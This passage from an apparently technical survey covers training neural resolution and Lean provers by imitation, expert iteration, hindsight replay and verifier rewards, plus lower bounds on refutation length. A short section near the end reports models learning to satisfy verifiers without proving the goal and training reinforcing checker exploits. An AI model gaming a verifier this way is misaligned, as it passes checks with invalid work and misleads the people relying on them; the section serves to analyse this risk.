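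Something similar can happen outside such constructed tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 on school maths problems and gave it extra internal steps before its answer, using vectors instead of words. When only the final answer counted towards the loss, the model did no better than one without the extra steps, and much worse than one that learned from written steps. The training signal was concentrated on the first internal step and barely reached the later ones.

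### Grading steps and grading results

The analogous comparison in reinforcement learning is between process supervision, which grades each step of a solution, and outcome supervision, which grades only the result. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in solution length, as long as the training data cover the relevant situations well.

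Their method takes solutions that have only a total score and looks for step scores that add up to the totals. If a step occurs in many solutions, its effect on the total can be estimated. The resulting error is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C/N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions, and C measures coverage. More exactly, C is the largest ratio between how often the policy under evaluation takes a given action in a given situation and how often the data include it. For a fixed error, this bound on N grows with the cube of H. At 100 steps that is a factor of a million, so "polynomial" can still mean a great deal of data, though the bound may be far from tight.

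Both kinds of data in Jia and colleagues' theorem contain every step of the solution and differ only in the grades. A SAT label comes with no steps, so the theorem is not evidence against proof supervision. The equivalent of their outcome supervision would be a full list of resolutions with one score for the whole list, and NeuroSAT was not trained on such lists. The theorem is more relevant to a prover that generates its own attempts and learns only whether each one succeeded.

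*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a result more favourable to grading steps. When a verifier must learn to spot errors in a chain of n steps, outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples as step supervision, because any step could have caused a given failure. This factor is 6.7 for 20 steps, which matched the paper's experiment, and 21.7 for 100 steps. Both results can hold because n/ln n is well within a polynomial factor.

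Whether grading each step works better than grading only the outcome has depended on the task. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to grade solutions to competition maths problems, then used each one to pick the best of many attempts. In a controlled test, all the graders learned from the same solutions, graded by a larger model. Those trained on step grades picked correct solutions more often than the others at every size of training set. Earlier research on easier school maths, however, had found little difference in final performance. Lightman and colleagues also found that graders learned less well from checks of the final answer alone than from the larger model's judgement of the whole solution, because some solutions reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

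### Labels that a model can guess without reasoning

A label is an even weaker signal when a superficial feature of the problem predicts it. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports an example in ProofWriter, a widely used set of logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premises or contradicts them. In the test data, 96% of the contradicted hypotheses contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow. A program that ignores the premises and only checks the hypothesis for a negation scores 94.5%.

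Juran and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion because of the same kind of cue. To test whether models learn more from problems that need long proofs, they built two training sets whose problems were generated from equally long proofs, about 5.8 steps on average. Nearly all of those steps were unavoidable in one set, meaning that they occurred in every possible proof, compared with only 2.5 in the other. At first, the set with more unavoidable steps seemed to train better models, with a gain of 11 percentage points on one test, but negation also predicted the label much better in that set. After they balanced negation, 14 training runs showed no clear difference on any of the eight tests.

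These models learned from labels, so the experiment doesn't test proof supervision directly. It is still a reason for caution about comparisons like the one between NeuRes and NeuroSAT, because a gain larger than NeuRes's 6.65 points disappeared when the researchers controlled for one hidden difference. This kind of cue is unlikely to explain NeuRes's lead, because the two formulas in an SR pair differ in only one literal.

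Juran and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to the claim of Ghanem and colleagues. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to write proofs, and its verdicts were less accurate than those of a model trained on answers alone. Accuracy didn't change when the model gave its verdict before the proof. When the proof came first, accuracy rose by 3 points on the kind of logic the model had trained on and fell by 7 on another set of problems.

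The proofs were often poor. On new problems that required 16 or more steps, the best of these models gave a correct answer and cited enough premises to support it only 24% of the time. Juran and colleagues didn't check the intermediate steps, so the share of valid proofs may be lower.

Larger models have gained more from proofs, though perhaps not in the way that Ghanem and colleagues describe. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Zhou, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on worked proofs. On FLD, a set of synthetic deduction problems, training on proofs in ordinary English raised accuracy from 31.7% to 67.5% for one model and from 46.6% to 71.0% for the other. The gains were much smaller on FOLIO, which wasn't in the training data. After examining the models' internal states, Zhou and colleagues concluded that training had mainly improved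 how the models wrote out steps and had done less to help them recognise the right answer internally. They compared the trained models with prompting methods but not with models fine-tuned on labels, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain required proofs.

NeuRes is a small graph network trained from scratch on formulas, and its representations could well benefit more from training on proofs than a language model's. But the language-model results make it hard to conclude that training on proofs generally produces better representations.

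### The cost of imitating a solver

During training with teacher forcing, the code applies the teacher's step whatever NeuRes chose, so the next choice always starts from a set of clauses that the solver produced. At test time, the code applies the network's own choices, and one unusual choice can lead to a set of clauses unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

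The effect could be severe over a long proof. A network that agreed with the teacher on 95% of its choices would have a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of following a 100-step proof to the end. However, resolution tolerates mistakes unusually well, because a useless step adds a clause without removing any, so every pair that was available before is still available. The version of NeuRes that only imitated its teacher still refuted 95.2% of formulas, probably because its mistakes mostly made proofs longer and seldom made them impossible.

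Imitation also penalises good choices that the teacher didn't make. Suppose the teacher proof for the five-clause example were the five-step refutation. A network that preferred clauses 1 and 3, which begin the shortest refutation, would have the same loss as one that preferred a useless pair with equal confidence. The loss measures agreement with the solver, even on unnecessary steps, rather than how close a choice brings the proof to the empty clause.

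Training a network to copy one satisfying assignment per formula can fail badly on some kinds of formula. *G4SATBench* reports that, on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, a NeuroSAT network trained this way solved 88.47% of the satisfiable ones, compared with 79.79% for a network whose loss accepted any satisfying assignment. On formulas designed to resemble industrial ones, the network trained to copy solved only 0.27%, compared with 89.34% for the other. *G4SATBench* suggests that these formulas may have many satisfying assignments, so a network trained to reproduce one is penalised for finding the others.

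Mojžíšek and colleagues deal with this by choosing the target after the network has made its prediction. A solver finds the satisfying assignment closest to the prediction, and the network learns from it. This helped most on formulas with many solutions, but it requires a solver run for each formula during training. Doing the same for refutations would be harder, because the solver would have to find a good proof that begins with the network's choices.

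Although its loss rewarded only imitation, the version of NeuRes trained without replacement proofs found a shorter refutation than its teacher's for about 18% of its training formulas. These refutations were on average 24% shorter, but using them would have removed only about 3% of the steps in the whole training set. A program can confirm that each shorter proof is correct, so it is safe to use as a new training target.

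## Using the checker during training

A correct proof, unlike a correct label, can often be improved, because an unsatisfiable formula usually has many refutations and some are much shorter than others. The five-clause formula has refutations of four steps and of five, and either remains valid if we add useless steps. A checker accepts any valid refutation, including those that no solver or person has written. A network can therefore generate its own proofs during training, and a small program can select the ones that are good enough to learn from.

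### Replacing the teacher's proofs

Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes this way, using a method called expert iteration: repeatedly training a model on the best checked solutions that it has found itself. Each unsatisfiable training formula has a stored proof, which at first is the one from BooleForce. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The network tries to refute the formula, choosing every pair of clauses itself.
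2. The resolution code derives each new clause and detects whether the run has reached the empty clause.
3. If it has, the program compares the length of the new proof with that of the stored one.
4. If the new proof is shorter, it replaces the stored proof.
5. The network trains on whichever proof is now stored, with the same step loss as before.

A stored proof can get shorter but never longer, so a bad attempt wastes only computing time. For example, if the network finds the four-step refutation of the five-clause formula, the loss switches from penalising to rewarding the choice to start with clauses 1 and 3.

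The loop should also reduce the exposure bias that comes from imitating a solver. A replacement proof consists entirely of the network's own choices, so the network now trains on sets of clauses that it produces.

Expert iteration often has trouble getting started because a model that can't solve any problems produces no solutions to train on. NeuRes avoids this problem because every formula comes with a solver's proof. However, the loop only improves proofs of formulas that a solver has already refuted and adds no new formulas.

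### How much shorter the proofs became

The effect was large. This table compares the version that only imitated BooleForce with the version trained by replacement:

| | Imitation only | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher proofs shortened | 17.82% | 90.08% |
| Average cut in those proofs | 23.55% | 33.51% |
| Cut in total steps of the training set | 3.07% | 31.85% |
| Proof length on new formulas, relative to the teacher's | 1.67 | 1.15 |
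| New formulas refuted | 95.2% | 100% |

In the published example, NeuRes cut a teacher proof from 20 steps to 10. Ghanem and colleagues chose a small example to save space and report that NeuRes cut more than 400 steps from other proofs. The loop replaced each shortened proof 6.6 times on average, and one proof 23 times.

The loop also changed which proofs the network could shorten. If the imitating network's cuts had been spread evenly over short and long proofs, they would have removed about 4.2% of all steps (17.82% of proofs times a 23.55% reduction). They removed only 3.07%, so they must have come mostly from short proofs. The same calculation gives 30.2% for the replacement version, which actually removed 31.85%, so long proofs shrank at least as much as short ones.

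The network's proofs of new formulas were still 15% longer than the solver's, even though its training proofs had become a third shorter. Each stored training proof is the best of many attempts during training, while a new formula gets a single attempt. The improvement from 1.67 to 1.15 may understate the gain, because the average covers only formulas that the network refuted, and the replacement version also refuted the hard ones on which the imitating version had run out of steps.

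Some of the shortening may not have required learning. A proof often contains clauses that play no part in deriving the empty clause, and a simple program can delete them by tracing the proof backwards from the end. Ghanem and colleagues describe this trimming only for a variant that carries out the network's three or five highest-scoring resolutions before running the network again. If the ordinary version kept its unused steps, the loop could have shortened proofs partly by teaching the network to avoid them.

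The variant itself gave a further large reduction:

| Resolutions per network run | Proof length | Network runs | Formulas certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 100% |

These figures are for SR(40). The last column includes satisfiable formulas, and the other two are again relative to the length of the teacher proof. Where the teacher needed 100 steps, the version with three resolutions would run the network about 49 times, derive up to 147 clauses and keep about 57. It discards most of the clauses it derives, but its final proof is little more than half as long as the teacher's. This version was also faster because it ran the network less often, taking 54 milliseconds per unsatisfiable formula instead of 88. Its trimmed proofs would probably make even better training targets than the ones used in the training loop.

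### Learning from failed attempts

The NeuRes loop discards any attempt that doesn't reach the empty clause. This wastes valid proofs. Resolution is sound, so every clause derived in a failed attempt follows from the original formula, and the steps that led to that clause are a proof of it.

In *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021) used this fact to train a resolution prover for first-order logic without teacher proofs. Hindsight experience replay is a reinforcement learning method. When an agent misses its goal, the method treats the state the agent reached as the goal and trains the agent on the run as a success.

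The first three clauses of the five-clause formula, "A or not-B or C", "B or C or D" and "not-A or not-B", show how this works for resolution. Setting C to true and B to false satisfies all three, so no prover can refute them. But the first three steps of the earlier refutation use only these clauses, and a prover that took those steps has proved that "C or D" follows from them. To turn this into a refutation, we add the negation of "C or D", which is the two clauses not-C and not-D. The result is the five-clause formula, and two more resolutions finish the proof. In the same way, any derived clause with k literals gives a new unsatisfiable formula whose refutation needs at most k further steps.

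Aygün and colleagues' network scores each clause by how likely it is to be useful for a given goal. For the goal "C or D", the clauses used to derive it are positive examples, and other clauses from the same run are negative ones. Negative examples can be wrong. If the run had also derived "not-B or C" but not used it to derive the goal, the network would learn to avoid that clause, although the shortest proof of "C or D" goes through it. Aygün and colleagues accept such errors because the negative examples still help the network focus its search.

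Hindsight turns a shortage of training data into a surplus. When a run derives thousands of clauses, each can serve as a goal, and the number of pairs of a goal and a useful clause can grow quadratically with the number of clauses. The system therefore uses only a sample. It favours small goals because the real goal, the empty clause, is the smallest possible, but keeps some large ones for variety.

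The experiment used 1,116 conjectures from TPTP, a standard library of problems for theorem provers, in 20 groups that each share a set of axioms. For each group, ten networks trained for seven days while 1,000 processors kept attempting the conjectures, with time limits from 3 seconds to about 51 minutes. The last column below covers two groups, both about the algebra of fields:

| Prover | All 1,116 conjectures | 278 on fields |
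|---|---|---|
| Basic prover, no learning | 490 | 15 |
| Learning from successful proofs only | 753 | 20 |
| Learning with hindsight | 949 | 152 |
| E, one hour per conjecture | 935 | 156 |
| E, seven days per conjecture | 972 | 172 |

E is a leading conventional prover with search rules hand-tuned over two decades, and it generated clauses about 26 times faster than the learned prover. The learned prover must have chosen its clauses much better to come so close to E.

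Hindsight matters most when the prover finds too few proofs to learn from. Two thirds of its benefit came from the problems about fields, where the basic prover found only 15 proofs and learning from those added just five more. On one large group of geometry problems, the basic prover already proved 86 of 164 conjectures, and both learning methods proved all 164.

The learned prover's proofs were shorter than E's for 921 of the 941 conjectures that both proved. This comparison favours the learned prover, which kept looking for shorter proofs after finding one and had many attempts at each conjecture, while E had at most six runs. The results are also weak evidence of how the system would perform on new problems, because it was scored on the same conjectures it had trained on.

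NeuRes could in principle use hindsight, since its failed runs also consist of valid resolutions. Hindsight would help little on SR formulas, which BooleForce refutes in milliseconds. For formulas that no solver can refute, it could supply proofs to learn from, but these would prove easier statements, and the network might not progress from them to the hard ones.

### Imitating accepted proofs or rewarding acceptance

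NeuRes is trained by imitation, even on proofs it generated itself. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces a proof and the checker's verdict is the reward. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory that covers both methods.

Their setting has a verifier, which is a fixed, efficient program, and a model that gives an answer and then tries to convince the verifier that the answer is correct. They may exchange several messages, and the record of the exchange is called a transcript. A refutation handed to a checker is the simplest case, with a single message. The verifier must meet two conditions:

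- Completeness: some prover can convince it of the correct answer on every input.
- Soundness: on every input, no prover can make it accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s.

Amit and colleagues then define the Verifiability of a model as the probability that the verifier accepts its answer on a random input. Verifiability is therefore an average over inputs, while the verifier's guarantees hold for every input. A model with Verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. For a correct checker of resolution proofs and assignments, s is zero. NeuRes certified 98.2% of SR(40) formulas, which is its Verifiability on that distribution.

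Transcript Learning is their version of imitation. It takes an input with an accepted transcript and adjusts the model's weights in the direction

(Π αs) · Σ ∇ log αs

where αs is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the product and sum run over all the tokens that the model has to write. Amit and colleagues prove that this direction increases, on average, the model's chance of reproducing the accepted transcript exactly. That chance is a lower bound on Verifiability, because the verifier may also accept other transcripts.

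Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no transcripts to copy. The model writes its own answer and proof, and the program runs the verifier on them. If the verifier accepts, the weights move in the direction Σ ∇ log αs, which makes the same output more likely. If it rejects, the weights stay the same. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update follows the gradient of Verifiability itself, so this method credits every valid proof. Because the model learns only from successes, one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts learns slowly, and one that never succeeds learns nothing. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with imitation and continuing with reinforcement learning.

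They tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide the left side of the equation, and hence 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The pair 2 and −5 also works. The verifier would accept it, but it would count as wrong under imitation if the training transcript had −1 and 3.

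The models were small transformers with 6.3 million weights:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Imitation | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitation with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained by plain imitation gave the right answer in many cases where it couldn't prove it. Training on proofs also didn't make the answers more accurate, which is weak evidence against the general claim that learning to prove improves a network's understanding of the problem. However, the baseline was already 99.8% accurate, so there was almost no room for improvement.

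Reinforcement learning was slow. Starting from a model that proved fewer than half of its answers, it took four million iterations to reach 78.3%. Imitation with intermediate steps took 100,000 iterations. Its training transcripts included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two numbers. This fits the parity results in the previous section. The model also proved answers for inputs that need more steps than its transcripts showed, so it did more than copy the algorithm.

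The theory also gives a reason to shorten proofs before imitating them. Amit and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of transcripts imitation needs. The bound grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so halving the length of the proofs would cut it to a quarter. They assume that the chance of reproducing a transcript is a concave function of the weights, which isn't true of real neural networks, so the bound is at best a rough guide to NeuRes.

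The NeuRes loop lies between the two methods. It trains by imitation, so every formula contributes at every pass, but the network's own accepted proofs can become the targets. It also favors short proofs, whereas a reward for acceptance alone is the same for a proof of 10 steps as for one of 20.

### The same loop in Lean

Developers of language models use the same loop to train provers for Lean, a proof assistant in which people can state and check almost any mathematics. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, ran eight rounds of it. They first had language models translate competition and school problems into Lean. Adding an existing collection brought the total to 1.78 million statements. The first round used an older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, as the prover. In each round, the current prover wrote 16 candidate proofs per statement, Lean checked them, and the accepted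 proofs joined the training set for the next prover.

When Lean accepted several proofs of one statement, Lin and colleagues kept one at random, so nothing in their loop favoured short proofs. Their aim was to prove more statements, and by the end they had proofs of over 800,000. The final model solved 57.6% of the miniF2F benchmark problems within 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for the older model. The prover improved fairly steadily from round to round, but the researchers also added new statements along the way, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the loop itself.

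Checking, which costs NeuRes almost nothing, was a major expense here. Each round took:

- 6 hours on 64 H100 processors to write the proofs;
- 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors to check them;
- about 12 hours on 4 H100s for each pass of training.

At 80,000 processor-hours for some 28 million proofs, each check averages about 10 seconds. A single Lean command can start a long automatic search that the checker must run, while a resolution step only merges two clauses.

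Lin and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the finished model. This raised its miniF2F score above 60%, but they found that the resulting models tended to overfit to "shortcuts" and gained less from extra attempts. A likely reason is that rewarding any successful attempt makes a model's attempts more alike, so later ones add little.

Failed Lean proofs can also be useful. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) paired failed proofs with accepted proofs of the same statements, and trained models to turn the failed proof into the accepted one using Lean's error messages. This is feasible because the messages are repetitive. For one prover on miniF2F, three kinds of message made up just over half of all errors. The most common was that an automatic routine for inequalities had found no contradiction. Li and colleagues then ran expert iteration on repairs. The prover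 revised its latest failed proof until Lean accepted one or the budget ran out, and the successful chains of revisions became new training data.

Unlike hindsight, this method turns a failed Lean proof into a training example only if the prover eventually proves the same statement, so statements it never proves contribute nothing. Hindsight uses the failed run as a proof of something else.

### What acceptance does not reward

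A checker that examines steps one at a time doesn't test whether they lead to a proof. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation in verifiers that judge each step of a model's reasoning, where a solution can pass at every step without making progress on the problem. In NeuRes, every resolution is valid, so a reward for valid steps would teach the network nothing. The useful signals are reaching the empty clause and, in the replacement loop, reaching it in fewer steps, which indirectly penalises irrelevant steps.

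The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Lin and colleagues at first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, but withdrew one after learning that its Lean version misstated the original. Training can make this worse, because a mistranslated statement is sometimes easier to prove than the intended one, and easy statements are the first to enter the training set. Lin and colleagues used another language model to screen their translations, but that model can also make mistakes.

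The most serious problem is that models have learned to satisfy program verifiers without proving the goal. Any weakness in a checker, such as the defects Philipp found, becomes more dangerous when training rewards acceptance, because training can reinforce an exploit the model first found by chance. The danger is greater if the verifier is also a neural network. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train verifiers together with provers for tasks such as judging whether code meets an informal description, where nobody can write an exact checker. Such a verifier has to learn soundness from examples, and a prover may find cases the examples didn't cover.

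NeuRes gives a network much less room to exploit the checker. A model that writes Lean or program code can add an assumption, change a definition or produce text that the checker misreads. The NeuRes selector can only choose among valid pairs of existing clauses, so it can't edit the formula, write its own clauses or declare the proof finished.

That leaves the code that carries out the resolutions, and the preference for short proofs would push the network towards any bug in it. The faulty routine imagined earlier, for example, derives the empty clause from "x or y" and "not-x or not-y". If a training formula contained those two clauses, resolving them would give a one-step "refutation", which the loop would store as the best proof yet. It would then train the network to look for more like it. Accuracy on the training formulas wouldn't reveal the problem, because the formulas are unsatisfiable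 and only the proofs would be wrong. A separate LRAT checker could catch the error if it examined each new proof before the loop stored it.

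## Formulas whose resolution proofs are too long or too hard to find

A resolution prover can fail on an unsatisfiable formula because every refutation is too long to write down, or because short refutations exist but no known method reliably finds one in a reasonable time. Better training may help a network find short refutations, but it can't reduce the minimum length a formula requires.

### Three pigeons and two holes

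The best-known formulas with long refutations come from the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes if each pigeon needs its own. The formulas claim that they can. For pigeons a, b and c and two holes, let a1 mean that pigeon a is in hole 1, a2 that it is in hole 2, and so on. This gives six variables and nine clauses:

1. a1 or a2
2. b1 or b2
3. c1 or c2
4. not-a1 or not-b1
5. not-a1 or not-c1
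6. not-b1 or not-c1
7. not-a2 or not-b2
8. not-a2 or not-c2
9. not-b2 or not-c2

Clauses 1 to 3 put every pigeon in a hole, and the other six keep any two pigeons from sharing one.

If pigeon a is in hole 1, then b and c must both be in hole 2, which clause 9 forbids. This argument takes four resolution steps. Clauses 4 and 2 give "not-a1 or b2", and clauses 5 and 3 give "not-a1 or c2". Resolving the first of these with clause 9 gives "not-a1 or not-c2", and the last two results give not-a1. Four similar steps give not-a2, and two more with clause 1 give the empty clause, for a total of ten.

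Van Gelder gives the size of the best known refutation for P pigeons as (P − 1)(P + 2)2^(P−3) clauses, which is also ten for three pigeons. It grows quickly:

| Pigeons | Variables | Clauses in the formula | Best known refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | 42 | 133 | 864 |
| 8 | 56 | 204 | 2,240 |
| 13 | 156 | 949 | 184,320 |
| 19 | 342 | 3,097 | about 25 million |
| 40 | 1,560 | 30,460 | about 225 trillion |

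Most of the proof-writing solvers in a 2007 competition needed more than an hour of processor time on pigeonhole formulas with more than 10 to 13 pigeons. One solver, tts, which was designed for small structured formulas, reached 19 pigeons, and its proofs were within a constant factor of the best known size.

### Why no short refutation exists

The table doesn't rule out much shorter refutations that nobody has found. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the size of the pigeonhole formula bounds the length of its shortest refutation. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state more precisely that, for some constant δ > 0 and all large enough n, every refutation for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least 2^(δn) steps. Their proof uses a game that Pudlák devised.

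In the game, a defendant claims that the pigeons fit, and a prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 5?" The prosecutor writes down the answers and may later erase some of them. The prosecutor wins once the record puts two pigeons in one hole or rules out every hole for some pigeon. An instruction book has a page for every record that can come up, and each page gives the next question to ask or the answers to erase.

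Any refutation can be turned into such a book. The prosecutor starts at the empty clause and asks about the variable resolved on in the last step. Either answer makes one of the two parent clauses false. The prosecutor moves to that parent, erases any notes not needed to make it false, and repeats this until the record contradicts an original clause. Each clause in the refutation needs at most two pages, so a short refutation gives a short book.

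We still have to show that every book that always wins is long. Suppose the defendant secretly assigns n/4 randomly chosen pigeons to random holes and answers accordingly. For any other pigeon, the defendant says no until the record rules out half the holes, and then privately reserves a free hole for it. Nordström and de Rezende prove that this defendant can't lose until the record contains, for each of n/4 pigeons at once, either its hole or at least n/2 holes that it isn't in. Any one such record has only an exponentially small chance of agreeing with a random secret assignment. The prosecutor has to win against every assignment, so the book needs exponentially many pages with such records.

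### Odd sums and random clauses

Tseitin formulas are hard for resolution because of parity. Each edge of a graph is a variable, and each node is labeled odd or even, with an odd number of odd nodes. The formula requires the number of true edges at each node to match its label. These requirements can't all hold, because each true edge is counted at two nodes, so the total is even, while an odd number of odd nodes would make it odd. In the smallest interesting case, a triangle with three odd nodes, each pair of edges must have opposite values, which is impossible for three edges.

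Solving the requirements as equations reveals the contradiction at once, but resolution needs exponentially many steps on large, well-connected graphs. Hirsch (2026) proves such a bound in *Exponential lower bounds for Resolution* using width, the number of literals in a refutation's longest clause. A formula with a short refutation also has one whose clauses are all fairly narrow, so if every refutation of a formula must contain a very wide clause, every refutation is long.

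Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas are hard too. If the number of literals per clause is fixed at three or more, and the number of clauses per variable is fixed at a high enough value, then as the number of variables grows, nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable and have only exponentially long refutations. Their result covers typical formulas from a distribution, while Haken's covers one specially constructed family. The usual explanation is expansion, which means that any small group of clauses contains many different variables, so a contradiction has to involve a large part of the formula. Beame uses expansion to prove lower bounds in *Proof Complexity and Its Applications*.

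The theorem is a reason to expect that refutations of the SR formulas on which Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes grow exponentially with the number of variables. It doesn't cover these formulas directly, because their clauses vary in length and generation stops at the first clause that makes the formula unsatisfiable.

### What these bounds mean for a neural prover

A lower bound on length applies to every prover that outputs resolution proofs, whatever its architecture or training. A better selector can avoid useless steps, and expert iteration can replace long proofs with shorter ones, but neither can produce a proof shorter than the minimum. At a million resolutions per second, a prover would need about seven years to write the best known refutation of the pigeonhole formula for 40 pigeons.

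Despite these bounds, a network can still give the correct verdict without a certificate. It might learn to recognise pigeonhole formulas by their shape, as NeuroUNSAT apparently did with its three planted contradictions. The bounds don't affect satisfiable formulas, whose certificates are always short, and they don't rule out short refutations for many formulas that people want to solve. For example, BooleForce refuted one of Van Gelder's benchmarks, with 108,786 variables, in about ten minutes.

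### Short refutations that are hard to find

Even when a short refutation exists, a prover still has to find it. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can refute every unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest refutation. This time limit would still allow exponential time on pigeonhole formulas, because s is exponential for them.

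The proof turns any 3-SAT formula F into another formula, G, which roughly encodes the statement that F has a refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, that statement is false, and resolution can refute G quickly by going through the supposed refutation line by line. A satisfying assignment of F would have to make every line true, including the empty clause at the end, which no assignment can satisfy.

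If F is unsatisfiable, refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of that length. Atserias and Müller expected this to be hard for resolution but couldn't prove it for the most natural version of G, so they used a more complicated one. Writing r for the size of G, they show that:

- if F is satisfiable, G has a refutation shorter than r^c;
- if F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation of length 2^(r^(1/d)) or less.

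The constants c and d can be as close as we like to 1 and 2. An algorithm that always found short refutations quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT. One could run it on G for a polynomial number of steps, and F would be satisfiable if and only if it found a refutation.

A trained network with a polynomial limit on its running time is an algorithm in this sense. If P and NP differ, it must fail to find short refutations of some formulas, however much computing went into training it. Training a separate network for each formula size would avoid the problem only if small circuits could solve every problem in NP, which most theorists also doubt. The theorem also limits proof shortening. Expert iteration removed about a third of the steps from NeuRes's training proofs, but unless P = NP, no fast method can determine in general how close the shortened proofs are to the shortest possible.

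This is a worst-case result, and the formulas in the proof are artificial. A network could fail on all of them and still find short refutations for every formula its users have. The theorem also allows methods that are slow but faster than brute force. Atserias and Müller describe one that searches for refutations with narrow clauses. On a 3-SAT formula with n variables whose shortest refutation has length s, it takes time n^(O(√(n log s))), which is far less than 2^n when n is large and s is small.

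### Proofs of many terabytes

Solvers have produced enormous proofs for mathematical problems that are simple to state. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two sets so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They found that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. After simplification, the unsatisfiable formula had only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses, yet its DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes.

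Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, showed that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be given five colours so that no a, b and a + b all have the same colour, and that the numbers up to 161 can't. The proof of impossibility is about ten times larger still:

| Proof | Size | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gelder's largest, plain resolution | 1,611 GB | about 10 processor minutes | 166 processor minutes, over six days |
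| Pythagorean triples, DRAT | almost 200 TB | about 2 days on 800 cores | see below |
| Schur number five, DRAT | over 2,000 TB | 14 processor years | 36 processor years |

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run of the Pythagorean triples proof. The solver took 508 processor days and wrote 175 terabytes in RUP format. Adding hints took another 871 days and increased the size to 389 terabytes. Checking the proof with a formally verified checker then took 2,608 days.

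These sizes depend on the solver and the conversion tools as well as on the problem, so they are not lower bounds. Most of the size of Van Gelder's largest proof comes from an inefficient converter. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), on how cubes can fill seven-dimensional space, reports 224 GB of DRAT proofs with 6.18 billion added clauses, of which the checker needed only 639 million. The Pythagorean triples proof, however, uses DRAT steps that go beyond resolution, so a plain resolution proof might have to be even longer.

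NeuRes could not handle proofs on this scale in its present form, because with 639 million clauses its attention grid would have about 4 × 10^17 cells. Heule and colleagues made their problem manageable by splitting it into a million cases, which conventional solvers refuted separately. A neural prover could also work on separate cases, with a smaller grid for each, but it would still have to choose every resolution step.

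### NeuRes on larger formulas

The published tests of NeuRes on larger formulas provide little evidence about long refutations. Ghanem and colleagues ran it for at most 1,000 iterations on five SR distributions with up to 200 variables, five times as many as in training. They report that NeuRes solved more formulas than NeuroSAT on the first attempt at every size, and more by the end of the run at every size above 40 variables.

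However, the graph of these results shows a "SAT success rate", and NeuroSAT can't certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, so the comparison must be about finding satisfying assignments. An assignment for 200 variables is only five times as long as one for 40, whereas refutations may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ghanem and colleagues give no success rate for unsatisfiable formulas with more than 40 variables.

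The timings on SR(40) suggest that refuting formulas would be harder to scale than finding satisfying assignments. NeuRes found assignments faster than BooleForce, averaging 2.3 milliseconds against 4, but was about 18 times slower at refuting. The comparison is rough, because NeuRes was a Python prototype and BooleForce is written in C.

The gap would probably widen on longer proofs. NeuRes recomputes its attention grid at every step, and the grid grows with the proof. Once a refutation is much longer than the original formula, doubling its length multiplies the total attention computation by about eight. Ghanem and colleagues suggest dropping clauses with low attention scores, which would limit the grid's size but could discard a clause that the proof needs later.

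A limit of 1,000 iterations would also rule out some fairly small formulas. The best known refutation of the pigeonhole formula has 864 clauses for seven pigeons and 2,240 for eight, so at one resolution per iteration, NeuRes could complete only the first. The formula for eight pigeons has 204 clauses, about as many as an SR(40) formula.

### Shorter proofs through new definitions

Extended resolution lets a prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. To define x as "a and b", it adds three clauses: "x or not-a or not-b", "not-x or a" and "not-x or b". These clauses can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because we can always give x the value its definition requires.

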